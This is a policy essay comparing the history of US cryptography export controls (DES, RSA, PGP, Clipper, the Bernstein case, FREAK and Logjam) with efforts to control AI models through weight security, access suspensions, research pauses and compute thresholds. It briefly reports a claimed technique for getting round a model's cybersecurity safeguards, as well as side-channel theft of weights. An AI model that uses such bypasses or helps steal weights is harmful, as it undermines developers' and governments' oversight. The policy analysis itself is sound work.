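According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), cryptography was an almost entirely military technology after the Second World War. The few private companies that made cipher machines sold them mainly to governments. The United States put all cryptography on its munitions list, which covers military goods that need a State Department licence for export. The rule cost American companies little while they had few foreign customers.

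The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, also influenced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the first widely used civilian cipher. IBM designed DES, and the government adopted it in 1977. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history for Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that the NSA wanted IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. Each bit is a 1 or a 0, so removing one halves the number of possible keys, and removing eight made the key 256 times easier to find by trial and error.

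### A method anyone could read

Older ciphers used the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other securely. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way around this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which decrypts it.

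A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system, RSA. The user picks two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* along with a number *e*. To send a message *m*, written as a number, the sender calculates

*c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The user recovers the message by calculating *c*ᵈ mod *n*, where *d* is the private key. If *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, then *n* = 33, and *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 will work. The message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ is 64, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who can factor *n* into *p* and *q* can work out *d*. That is trivial for 33 but gets far harder as the primes grow.

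The MIT researchers offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

### The attempt to control research

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work, warning that articles on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. Reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Hellman presented his students' papers for them at a conference that October, because a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case, but nobody prosecuted him.

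The NSA also tried a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention. It imposed one on a patent application by a University of Wisconsin professor, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then had a bill drafted to restrict research, but it had no chance in Congress, so he settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication. The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because cryptography had found so many uses.

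The agency had more influence over research grants and technical standards, though it made mistakes there too. It had approved the grant application that paid for Rivest's work on RSA, because the wording was too general for its reviewers to foresee where the research might lead.

### Export rules and short keys

Controlling products worked much better. A munitions licence could take weeks or months and required the exporter to name the final customer, which a company selling through shops and distributors often could not do. In 1992, the NSA and the Department of Commerce agreed to faster approval for products with keys of no more than 40 bits, in a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading software company. The rules also limited the public keys in these products to 512 bits. Public keys have to be longer because an attacker can break them by factoring a number, which is much quicker than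 trying every possible key of the same length.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could find the right one in about a month. Even encryption this weak could hinder intelligence agencies if enough people used it, because the agencies' equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording.

Outsiders soon showed that 40-bit encryption gave its users little protection. In 1995, a French researcher used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. In January 1996, an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 computer.

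### PGP and the printed book

The export rules were written for software that companies made and sold. In 1991, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no experience in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files. Its keys were far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year before the government dropped the case without explanation.

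Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was part of the reason. MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code, the text that programmers write, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. American law gives books strong protection, and the government did not challenge this one. Officials had already handled the same problem inconsistently in 1994, when they let an engineer export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs but required a licence for a diskette with the same programs.

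The National Research Council pointed out that, even without the book, a disk holding encryption software looks like any other disk, and a single copy taken abroad can be duplicated without limit.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the White House proposed to give the public strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. The Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split into halves held by the Commerce Department's standards institute and the Treasury. Both would release their halves to police who had legal authority for a wiretap.

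*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the reaction to Clipper. Only two of the 320 public comments the standards institute received were favourable. Diffie objected that Clipper would again make people trust a third party with their keys, which public-key cryptography had made unnecessary. Companies feared that the chip would become compulsory. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one cipher to which the government held the keys when PGP and other programs were available.

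In 1994, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found that the Clipper chip didn't work reliably for the police either. Each call carried a data field that let police identify the key needed to decrypt it. Blaze showed that a user could defeat this mechanism by trial and error and still use the strong cipher. The government had adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard that February, but few people ever bought it.

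### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had noticed that they covered encryption but not hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint. To show that this distinction was absurd, he wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for both the code and his academic paper about it. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

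The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999 (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, 1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the rules to be unconstitutional censorship because they required permission before publication, let officials refuse it on vague grounds of national interest, set no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and barred appeals to the courts.

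The government had argued that code differs from other writing because it can control a computer. The majority answered that a practical function does not remove the protection for the ideas in the text. The dissenting judge thought that most people who received encryption code wanted to use it rather than read it. The ruling was narrow because the court did not treat all software as speech and expressed no view on object code, the form that a computer runs.

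The *Bernstein* opinion never became a lasting precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the panel met. The court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000, and it ended in 2003 without resolving the constitutional question.

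### The price of breaking DES

In 1998, American officials still defended 56-bit DES as adequate. They claimed that breaking one message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks several months, or that even governments could not do it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to disprove these claims.

EFF's machine connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips, which tried one key after another. On 15 July 1998, it found the key to a test message after 56 hours. EFF said the machine had taken less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. Most of that was for one-time research and design, according to Rambus, so a second machine would have been much cheaper.

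At about 88 billion keys a second, the machine had tested only a quarter of the possible keys when it found the right one, which was somewhat lucky. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gives the average time as 4.5 days and notes that cryptographers had been accurately forecasting the falling cost of such a machine since the late 1970s.

Custom chips made searching for keys much cheaper. The MIT student's computer had tested about 10 keys a second for each dollar of its price, while EFF's machine tested about 350,000. The comparison is rough because the two ciphers were different. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible key at the speed of EFF's machine.

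| Key length | Where it was used or proposed | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1992 export agreement | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1998 international limit | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip | 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | What users wanted by the late 1990s | About 10²⁰ years |

Cheaper hardware therefore ruined the compromise over key length but did not weaken strong cryptography, because users could add bits to their keys with almost no extra computation, and each added bit doubled the work of breaking the cipher.

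### How the rules gave way

In 1996, a National Research Council panel advised the US government to promote the wide use of cryptography. The panel's view carried weight because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances and many had worked in government. That December, President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which regulates exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The licensing staff moved too, so exporters expected little to change.

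The government then offered to let companies export DES fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop products that let the authorities recover the keys. It dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after EFF broke DES, and allowed freer export of 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128 bits.

American officials had more success abroad, at first. In 1998, they persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to exempt mass-market encryption products only if their keys were 64 bits or shorter, which implied controls on anything stronger. Then evidence emerged that Echelon, a US-led surveillance network, might be spying on European businesses. European governments concluded that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from the United States, and their policies began to diverge from US policy.

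In the United States, five House committees approved a bill in 1999 to deregulate encryption exports. The Clinton administration loosened the rules before Congress could force it to. On 16 September, Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would no longer be a major factor in export decisions, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products of any strength after a single government review. Controls remained on many sales to foreign governments and on products for large communications networks, the main targets of American interception.

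### Why control failed

The government lost control of the ideas behind strong encryption when they were published in 1977, but publication did not bring encryption into everyday use. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign communications had become unreadable much more slowly than he had feared, because there was "a supply but no demand" for encryption.

Strong encryption was also hard to control because one programmer could write PGP, and people could run it on computers they already owned. The National Research Council thought governments could control encryption hardware about as well as traditional weapons, but not encryption software. The Clipper chip was an attempt to put cryptography back into hardware, and it failed partly because people could use software instead.

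Foreign suppliers mattered less than critics of the rules suggested. By March 1996, the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including many made outside the United States. But most foreign products were separate security programs, and a number of those the council examined had serious flaws. Few foreign companies built encryption into everyday software. American companies still made over half of the world's information technology sales, so restricting them affected users everywhere.

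Commercial demand probably decided the outcome. The ideas, the software and some foreign suppliers existed by the early 1990s, but the controls survived until the internet made encryption essential to online business. American computer companies, which typically made more than half their sales abroad, then had a strong reason and the money to fight the rules. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would not be secure enough for them if companies kept weakening it for export.

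Free-speech law made enforcement riskier, even though Bernstein's court victory did not last. Officials did not restrict printed code, and they rewrote their export rules before a higher court could strike them down.

### What the controls delayed and damaged

According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their ability to read foreign messages, and wanted the controls to delay that loss. The council judged that the controls had caused a meaningful delay. But Americans, who were free to buy encryption, also made little use of it, so lack of interest must explain part of the delay.

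Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. That overstates its success, because few civilians wanted strong encryption for most of that time. The controls probably made the most difference in the 1990s, so it is easier to defend the claim that they delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years than by decades. They did little against the most capable targets, because major powers designed their own ciphers.

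The rules also weakened security inside the United States. Making separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse one, so many companies sold a single weak version to everyone. The council heard that intruders had broken into one multinational's office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export restrictions had made it hard to install there.

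Some of the damage lasted long after the rules ended. Many servers still supported "export-grade" encryption in case old software needed it. In March 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that used that support against people with modern browsers. The attacker intercepted a browser's opening message and replaced it with a request for export-grade encryption. The server then sent back a 512-bit RSA key, which many browsers accepted even though they had not asked for it. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that factoring such a key took about seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing. An outside server used by the Australian state's online voting site was vulnerable less than two weeks before an election.

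A second attack, Logjam, did the same to the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented, as *The problem of popular primes* (2016) explains. In this method, two computers use a large public prime number to agree on a secret key, and the export rules had limited that prime to 512 bits. Much of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that work once and reuse the results against every server with the same prime. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) found a single 512-bit prime on almost a million mail servers, 64% of those it successfully scanned. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of web servers, still checked for both weaknesses 26 years after the United States lifted most of the controls.

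## How far the comparison with cryptography holds

Governments lost control of cryptography because its methods were public, a single programmer could turn them into a product, software crossed borders unnoticed and businesses came to depend on encryption. Free-speech law also made the rules risky to enforce. Some of these causes apply at least as strongly to AI models. Others are weaker for now because powerful models are expensive to train and need scarce chips to run, but rising efficiency weakens that protection every year.

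### Where AI models are as hard to control

A portable drive holding Kimi K3's weights looks like any other drive, just as a disk of encryption software looked like any other disk in the 1990s. Unlike PGP, the weights are too big to export as a printed book. At 500 numbers to a page, they would fill 5.6 billion pages. Their size can slow a thief down, but it hardly matters once the developer has published them, because anyone with a fast connection can download them in about half an hour.

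Commercial demand was probably the main reason governments relaxed the cryptography rules, and it came much earlier for AI. Public-key cryptography existed for well over a decade before the internet gave ordinary businesses a use for it. AI models had a mass market before governments tried to restrict them, so any restriction faces commercial opposition from the start.

Foreign suppliers are also stronger than they were in the 1990s. The best open-weight AI models come from China and trail the best closed models by about six months. Even if the United States stopped every American company from publishing weights, people could still download the Chinese models.

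### Rebuilding a cipher and rebuilding a model

Philip Zimmermann could write PGP alone from published ideas, but one programmer can't rebuild a frontier model from a published description, because that also takes training data and an enormous amount of computing power.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain in *Open-Access AI* that training a model compresses its training data into weights and loses information that nobody can reliably recover. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, but needs the original data to retrain it from scratch or change its basic design. They conclude that no engineer outside Meta could have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3. Source code is much more useful to a rival than weights are. Apple, for example, built the core of its Mac operating system on code that others had published.

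However, keeping the data private did not preserve Meta's lead, because Moonshot AI and Zhipu trained stronger models without that data. But both are companies with large budgets, so AI still differs from cryptography in how few organisations can supply it. A government that wants to contain a new capability therefore has to deal with a few organisations instead of every competent programmer. Once one of those organisations publishes a model, anyone can download it, including people who could not have trained it, just as most people who used PGP could not have written it.

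As training becomes more efficient, more people and organizations could supply a model of a given capability. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year and chips improve by 1.4× a year, an individual with $1,000 could match a $490 million model after about five years. It would take nine years if the compute fell threefold a year, and 13 years at the 1.9× that public methods have achieved in small training runs. These estimates are least reliable for very small budgets. A company or university may publish a similar model long before an individual can afford to train one.

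The user's hardware also matters more for AI than for cryptography. A message encrypted on a cheap home computer is as secure as one encrypted on a supercomputer, but an AI model does more work on more chips, and Kimi K3 needs at least eight data-centre chips to run at all. Efficiency gains are reducing this difference too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model with a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. At that rate, work that costs $72 an hour on a rented server today would cost $7 to $14 next year and no more than $3 the year after. Richer actors benefit from the same fall in price, so they could still run far more copies than a small group.

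### Protection and attack

A cipher mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide evidence of a crime, but it can't break into anyone's computer. When strong encryption spread, intelligence agencies lost access to some information, while businesses and the public got better security. A model that finds software flaws can help its user protect their own programs or attack someone else's, and the victim may never have used AI. The benefits of widespread encryption are therefore weak evidence that widespread access to such a model would turn out well.

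In cryptography, cheaper computing favoured the defender because users could choose longer keys. AI has no known equivalent to longer keys. A more efficient model helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, but defenders still have to get each repair to every user. This difference from cryptography matters more as efficiency rises, because more people can afford to attack.

### Why uranium is easier to control

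Only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than 80 years after the first test. One reason is that a bomb needs a physical material that inspectors can count. Enriched uranium contains an unusually large share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Its inspectors check a plant's records with a simple sum:

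material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

If a thief takes five kilograms of uranium from a plant, the closing stock will be five kilograms lower than the records imply. Copying a model's weights leaves the developer with everything it had before, so the same comparison would show no loss. Measurement errors can hide a small theft of uranium from a large plant, but even perfect measurement of the developer's own copies of the weights would not reveal copies elsewhere.

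Efficiency has helped nuclear proliferation as well. Gas centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that an older enrichment process needed, which makes an enrichment plant easier to hide. But each new bomb still needs its own uranium, and physics sets a minimum amount. Chips are the nearest thing AI has to a countable ingredient, and the number needed to train a model with a given capability falls every year. Once someone has trained the model, it can be copied without further training.

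### Muffett's argument against guarding weights

Alec Muffett, a security engineer, thinks attempts to protect weights will fail. His essay *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* responds to RAND's recommendations, such as keeping weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. He calls these "great infosec policy" but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier models, and compares them with earlier failed attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and the copying of music and films.

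Unix was an operating system owned by the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict licences, but programmers largely ignored these and shared and hoarded copies. According to Muffett, this went on from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free system with public source code, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out or survived in niches. He concludes that companies should publish as much as they can and stay ahead by innovating, and that those relying on regulators to protect their lead will lose.

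As evidence that AI is following the same path as cryptography, Muffett points out that less than two years after the first leak of a large company's model, people were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are that size, and DeepSeek chose to publish their weights. They show how fast a model can spread when it is released openly, but not that a developer can't guard one.

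Linux is a similar case, because its programmers wrote a replacement for Unix instead of copying AT&T's code. Better protection of the Unix source code might have kept students from getting it, but would not have stopped them from writing Linux. Similarly, no amount of security around one model can stop another developer from training an equally capable one. This supports Muffett's prediction that secrecy won't preserve a technological lead forever.

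Protection may still be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. By Muffett's own dates, the restrictions on Unix lasted 20 years before a free system replaced it. AT&T was also protecting a business, for which eventual failure may be as bad as early failure. A developer guarding a dangerous model can do some good merely by delaying its spread, whereas a six-month delay in copying a song brings no comparable benefit. If defenders repair half of the remaining serious flaws in their software every three months, for example, delaying attackers' access to the model by six months leaves them only a quarter as many flaws to exploit.

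If open-weight models will match a guarded model within six months, strict security keeps the capability from most attackers for only about that long. That delay may not be worth it if the security weakens the developer's own research or denies defenders the model.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The US government tried a much blunter restriction in 2026. In April, Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. In June, it gave the same organisations Mythos 5 and offered the public Fable 5, a model of similar ability that would not answer certain questions about biology and cybersecurity.

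On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association for information security and audit professionals, points out that a company can't easily sort hundreds of millions of users by citizenship unless it knows who they all are. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. They returned on 1 July.

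The episode shows how control of a cloud service differs from control of cryptography. No official in 1991 could have switched off the copies of PGP that people already had. But the June rule, like the old export rules, was about foreigners and also left Americans with a worse product. The export rules had led many companies to sell weak encryption to Americans as well.

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that the administration believed people could disable Fable's safeguards and get the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique reveal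 a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It admitted that someone would probably find a way around all of Fable's safeguards eventually, but argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

Anthropic was losing sales, so it had an interest in playing down the danger. But two days after the order, a large group of cybersecurity leaders outside the company also objected, calling the order misguided in an open letter to the administration. They argued that existing models, with the right supporting software, could already find flaws and write programs to exploit them.

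The security researcher Bruce Schneier went further, saying that smaller open models could sometimes match Fable and Mythos with skilful prompting. He expected other models to match their creativity and persistence "within months", with open-source models taking slightly longer. Events since then have partly supported him. In August, four months after Mythos Preview was released, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to it on Epoch AI's cyber index, but by October the best closed models had moved further ahead.

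Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, proposed judging such orders by whether the restriction meaningfully reduces the risk or mainly slows down people who are trying to make systems safer. By that standard, the June order looks poor because it took two models away from defenders, left similar abilities available from other companies, and did nothing to slow foreign developers.

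There is still a reasonable case for the power to issue such an order. A government may learn of a serious bypass before the developer can fix it. Suspending access for a few weeks is costly but reversible, whereas an attacker who has used the model to write a working exploit keeps the exploit. Cutting off foreign customers could also interrupt distillation, which Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of doing on a large scale. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

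### Whether a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially tell a single company that a particular transaction now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter covered every foreign national, but one rule it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

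The order depended on treating access to a model as an export. Under American rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a Fable customer sends and receives text without seeing the weights or source code, and the government has previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this reply is weak because the rules exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

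The law fits the weights themselves better, since giving someone the file probably does release the technology. But in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a rule that would have added model weights to the export-control list. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which could include published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

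Free-speech law may protect weights less than it protected cryptographers' source code. The *Bernstein* ruling rested on cryptographers' use of source code to exchange ideas. People can't read trillions of weights as they read source code, and the ruling did not cover object code, which weights resemble more closely. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Such a system would need to avoid the faults that the *Bernstein* judges found in the old rules. For example, those rules let officials refuse permission on vague grounds of national interest, and a letter that gives a company no specific reason has much the same fault.

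The administration then created a more regular system but kept its terms secret. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Outsiders don't know which models it covers or who may see it, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Under the cryptography rules, exporters at least knew that a 40-bit key would get faster approval.

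### The pause in code-breaking research

In December 2026, the dispute over AI extended to cryptography itself. On 2 December, the NSA announced that some encryption in use was weaker than experts had believed and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers to solve. The next day, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted only a small team to do any further work, in close coordination with the agency.

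The Reuters story *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that both companies and Google had paused. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says it was unclear whether all three had complied.

Some of the confusion arose because there were two sets of discoveries. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) distinguishes Anthropic's published work on post-quantum methods from unpublished findings about encryption in use today. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems or said how badly the findings weaken them.

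In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found the unpublished weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the results, would not publish their methods, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. The companies did not mention a pause, but they warned that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

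They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports keeping a dangerous discovery private while people work out how to respond, but opposes slowing the research that produces such discoveries. People trust a cipher because it has survived many attempts to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on its interests.

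The government's main concern appears to be theft. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but told officials they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A new attack on a cipher may fit into a few pages, so it is much easier to steal than the model that found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

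A pause leaves thieves less to steal but does not stop others from making the same discovery. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and Chinese developers kept working on cryptography, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. Falling costs will also let more researchers afford to search for such discoveries. If a search for a weakness costs $100 million in computing this year, and the price falls as fast as Gundlach and colleagues measured for other tasks, the same search will cost $10 million to $20 million next year.

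### The return of an old argument

The NSA's proposals resemble an earlier voluntary system in which cryptographers sent the agency their papers before publication. According to Geo News, the agency is considering a rule that would let it see significant code-breaking results from AI first. It may also require security clearances for sensitive work, which could prevent foreign cryptographers from seeing their own research. A University of Wisconsin professor faced a similar problem when the NSA imposed a secrecy order on his invention.

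The legal position is as unclear as it was in the 1970s. Reuters could not determine whether the new proposals would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The United States classifies sensitive nuclear research, but the free-speech problem is harder to avoid when restricting a mathematical paper than when restricting a file of weights.

In the 1970s, the NSA tried to restrict methods that would make people's messages safer. Today's unpublished findings would instead help people read messages that others have already encrypted, and the NSA wants the public to adopt stronger encryption. Keeping an attack secret can protect people until they have replaced the weak cipher, which gives the agency a better reason for secrecy than it had in 1977. But the agency also breaks codes, so it has an interest in learning about an attack before anyone else and keeping it private.

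The US government also has fewer people to persuade at home than it did in the 1970s, when a researcher needed little more than mathematics to build on the RSA report. The discoveries of 2026 came from unreleased models at a few companies that need the government's goodwill to sell their products. The government has no such influence abroad. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

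The NSA probably can't keep such discoveries to itself for long, as Soghoian argues, but it may need to keep a particular attack secret only until the most important systems have changed their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to change theirs by mid-2027, and many other organisations will take longer. Restricting access to the findings helps them during that time, but stopping the research would help only if the danger of theft were greater than the value of knowing which ciphers to replace first.

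## What limits on chips and a head start can still achieve

A government can respond to a dangerous capability by slowing its spread or by preparing for its arrival. Most plans for slowing it focus on chips, because training a frontier model still takes thousands of them, and inspectors can count chips more easily than copies of a file. Preparation relies on the head start, the period when only the first developers and the people they choose to share it with have the capability.

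### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or a training run. It lets officials identify the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone has tested them, and it spares small developers from having to comply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", so its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above a threshold, but another order revoked it in January 2025.

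As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability without crossing the threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 10,000 chips running for three months. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the same three-month run takes about 1,100 chips after two years and about 120 after four. After two years, a developer willing to train for a full year would need about 280 chips. If a capability first took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, a new model could match it while staying below the threshold in less than eight months if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or in less than four months if it falls tenfold.

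Kimi K2.5 suggests that this has already happened. It roughly matched GPT-5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) points out that developers of models below the threshold decide for themselves whether release is safe, unless a scientific panel intervenes.

Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ FLOP because the largest training runs have grown. That would keep the rule focused on the leading developers. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous capability would instead have to fall every year, and it would cover more and more developers. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute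 than GPT-3. They think a rule tied to a fixed capability could someday apply to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

Thresholds also depend on honest reporting. According to Ansari, neither the EU nor the United States has an independent way to check developers' compute figures, and a developer could avoid the rule by splitting a run between providers or distilling a stronger model. Fine-tuning one of DeepSeek's distilled students took roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

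### Barnett's plan for limiting training

Barnett examines how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development, even if they see no need to use it today. In his plan, states would ban training runs above a threshold, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, and let rival states check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models, which would make the plan less costly.

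Barnett wants the threshold to stop any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, and any model that could substantially help to build such a model or that someone could modify to do so. The threshold would therefore also have to stop an otherwise harmless model that is very good at AI research.

He focuses on training because a dangerous model is much harder to contain once it exists. Governments would then have to monitor every site that could run it, either to detect forbidden uses or to verify that the chips run only approved models. A model the size of Kimi K3 can run on a single eight-chip server if the chips have enough memory. The 10,000 chips in one training centre could be split into 1,250 such servers, each in a different building.

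Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. An inspector can confirm that one disk is empty but can't rule out a copy on another. Secure records of the training run would help, but Barnett warns that someone could still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which recovers secret data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. He would therefore monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for attempts to move the weights. Even that might fail, because someone could have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

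Rising efficiency would make the plan harder to enforce. Developers could train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. Developers could also use a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, so governments would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. In the 10,000-chip example, the training run would fit on a single data-centre chip after about eight years if efficiency tripled every year, or four years if it rose tenfold every year.

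A restriction meant to last more than a few months would therefore also need limits on research. Limiting researchers' chips would not be enough, because eight H100s could have supported about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue. He suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might notice if a rival recruited them for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified laboratories. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

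Barnett does not claim to know when it will be too late to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. So he recommends cheap early steps, such as finding existing stocks of chips, building location checks into new ones and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying it. These steps would make a later restriction easier to enforce, though they would not stop AI development.

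### How inspectors could verify a limit

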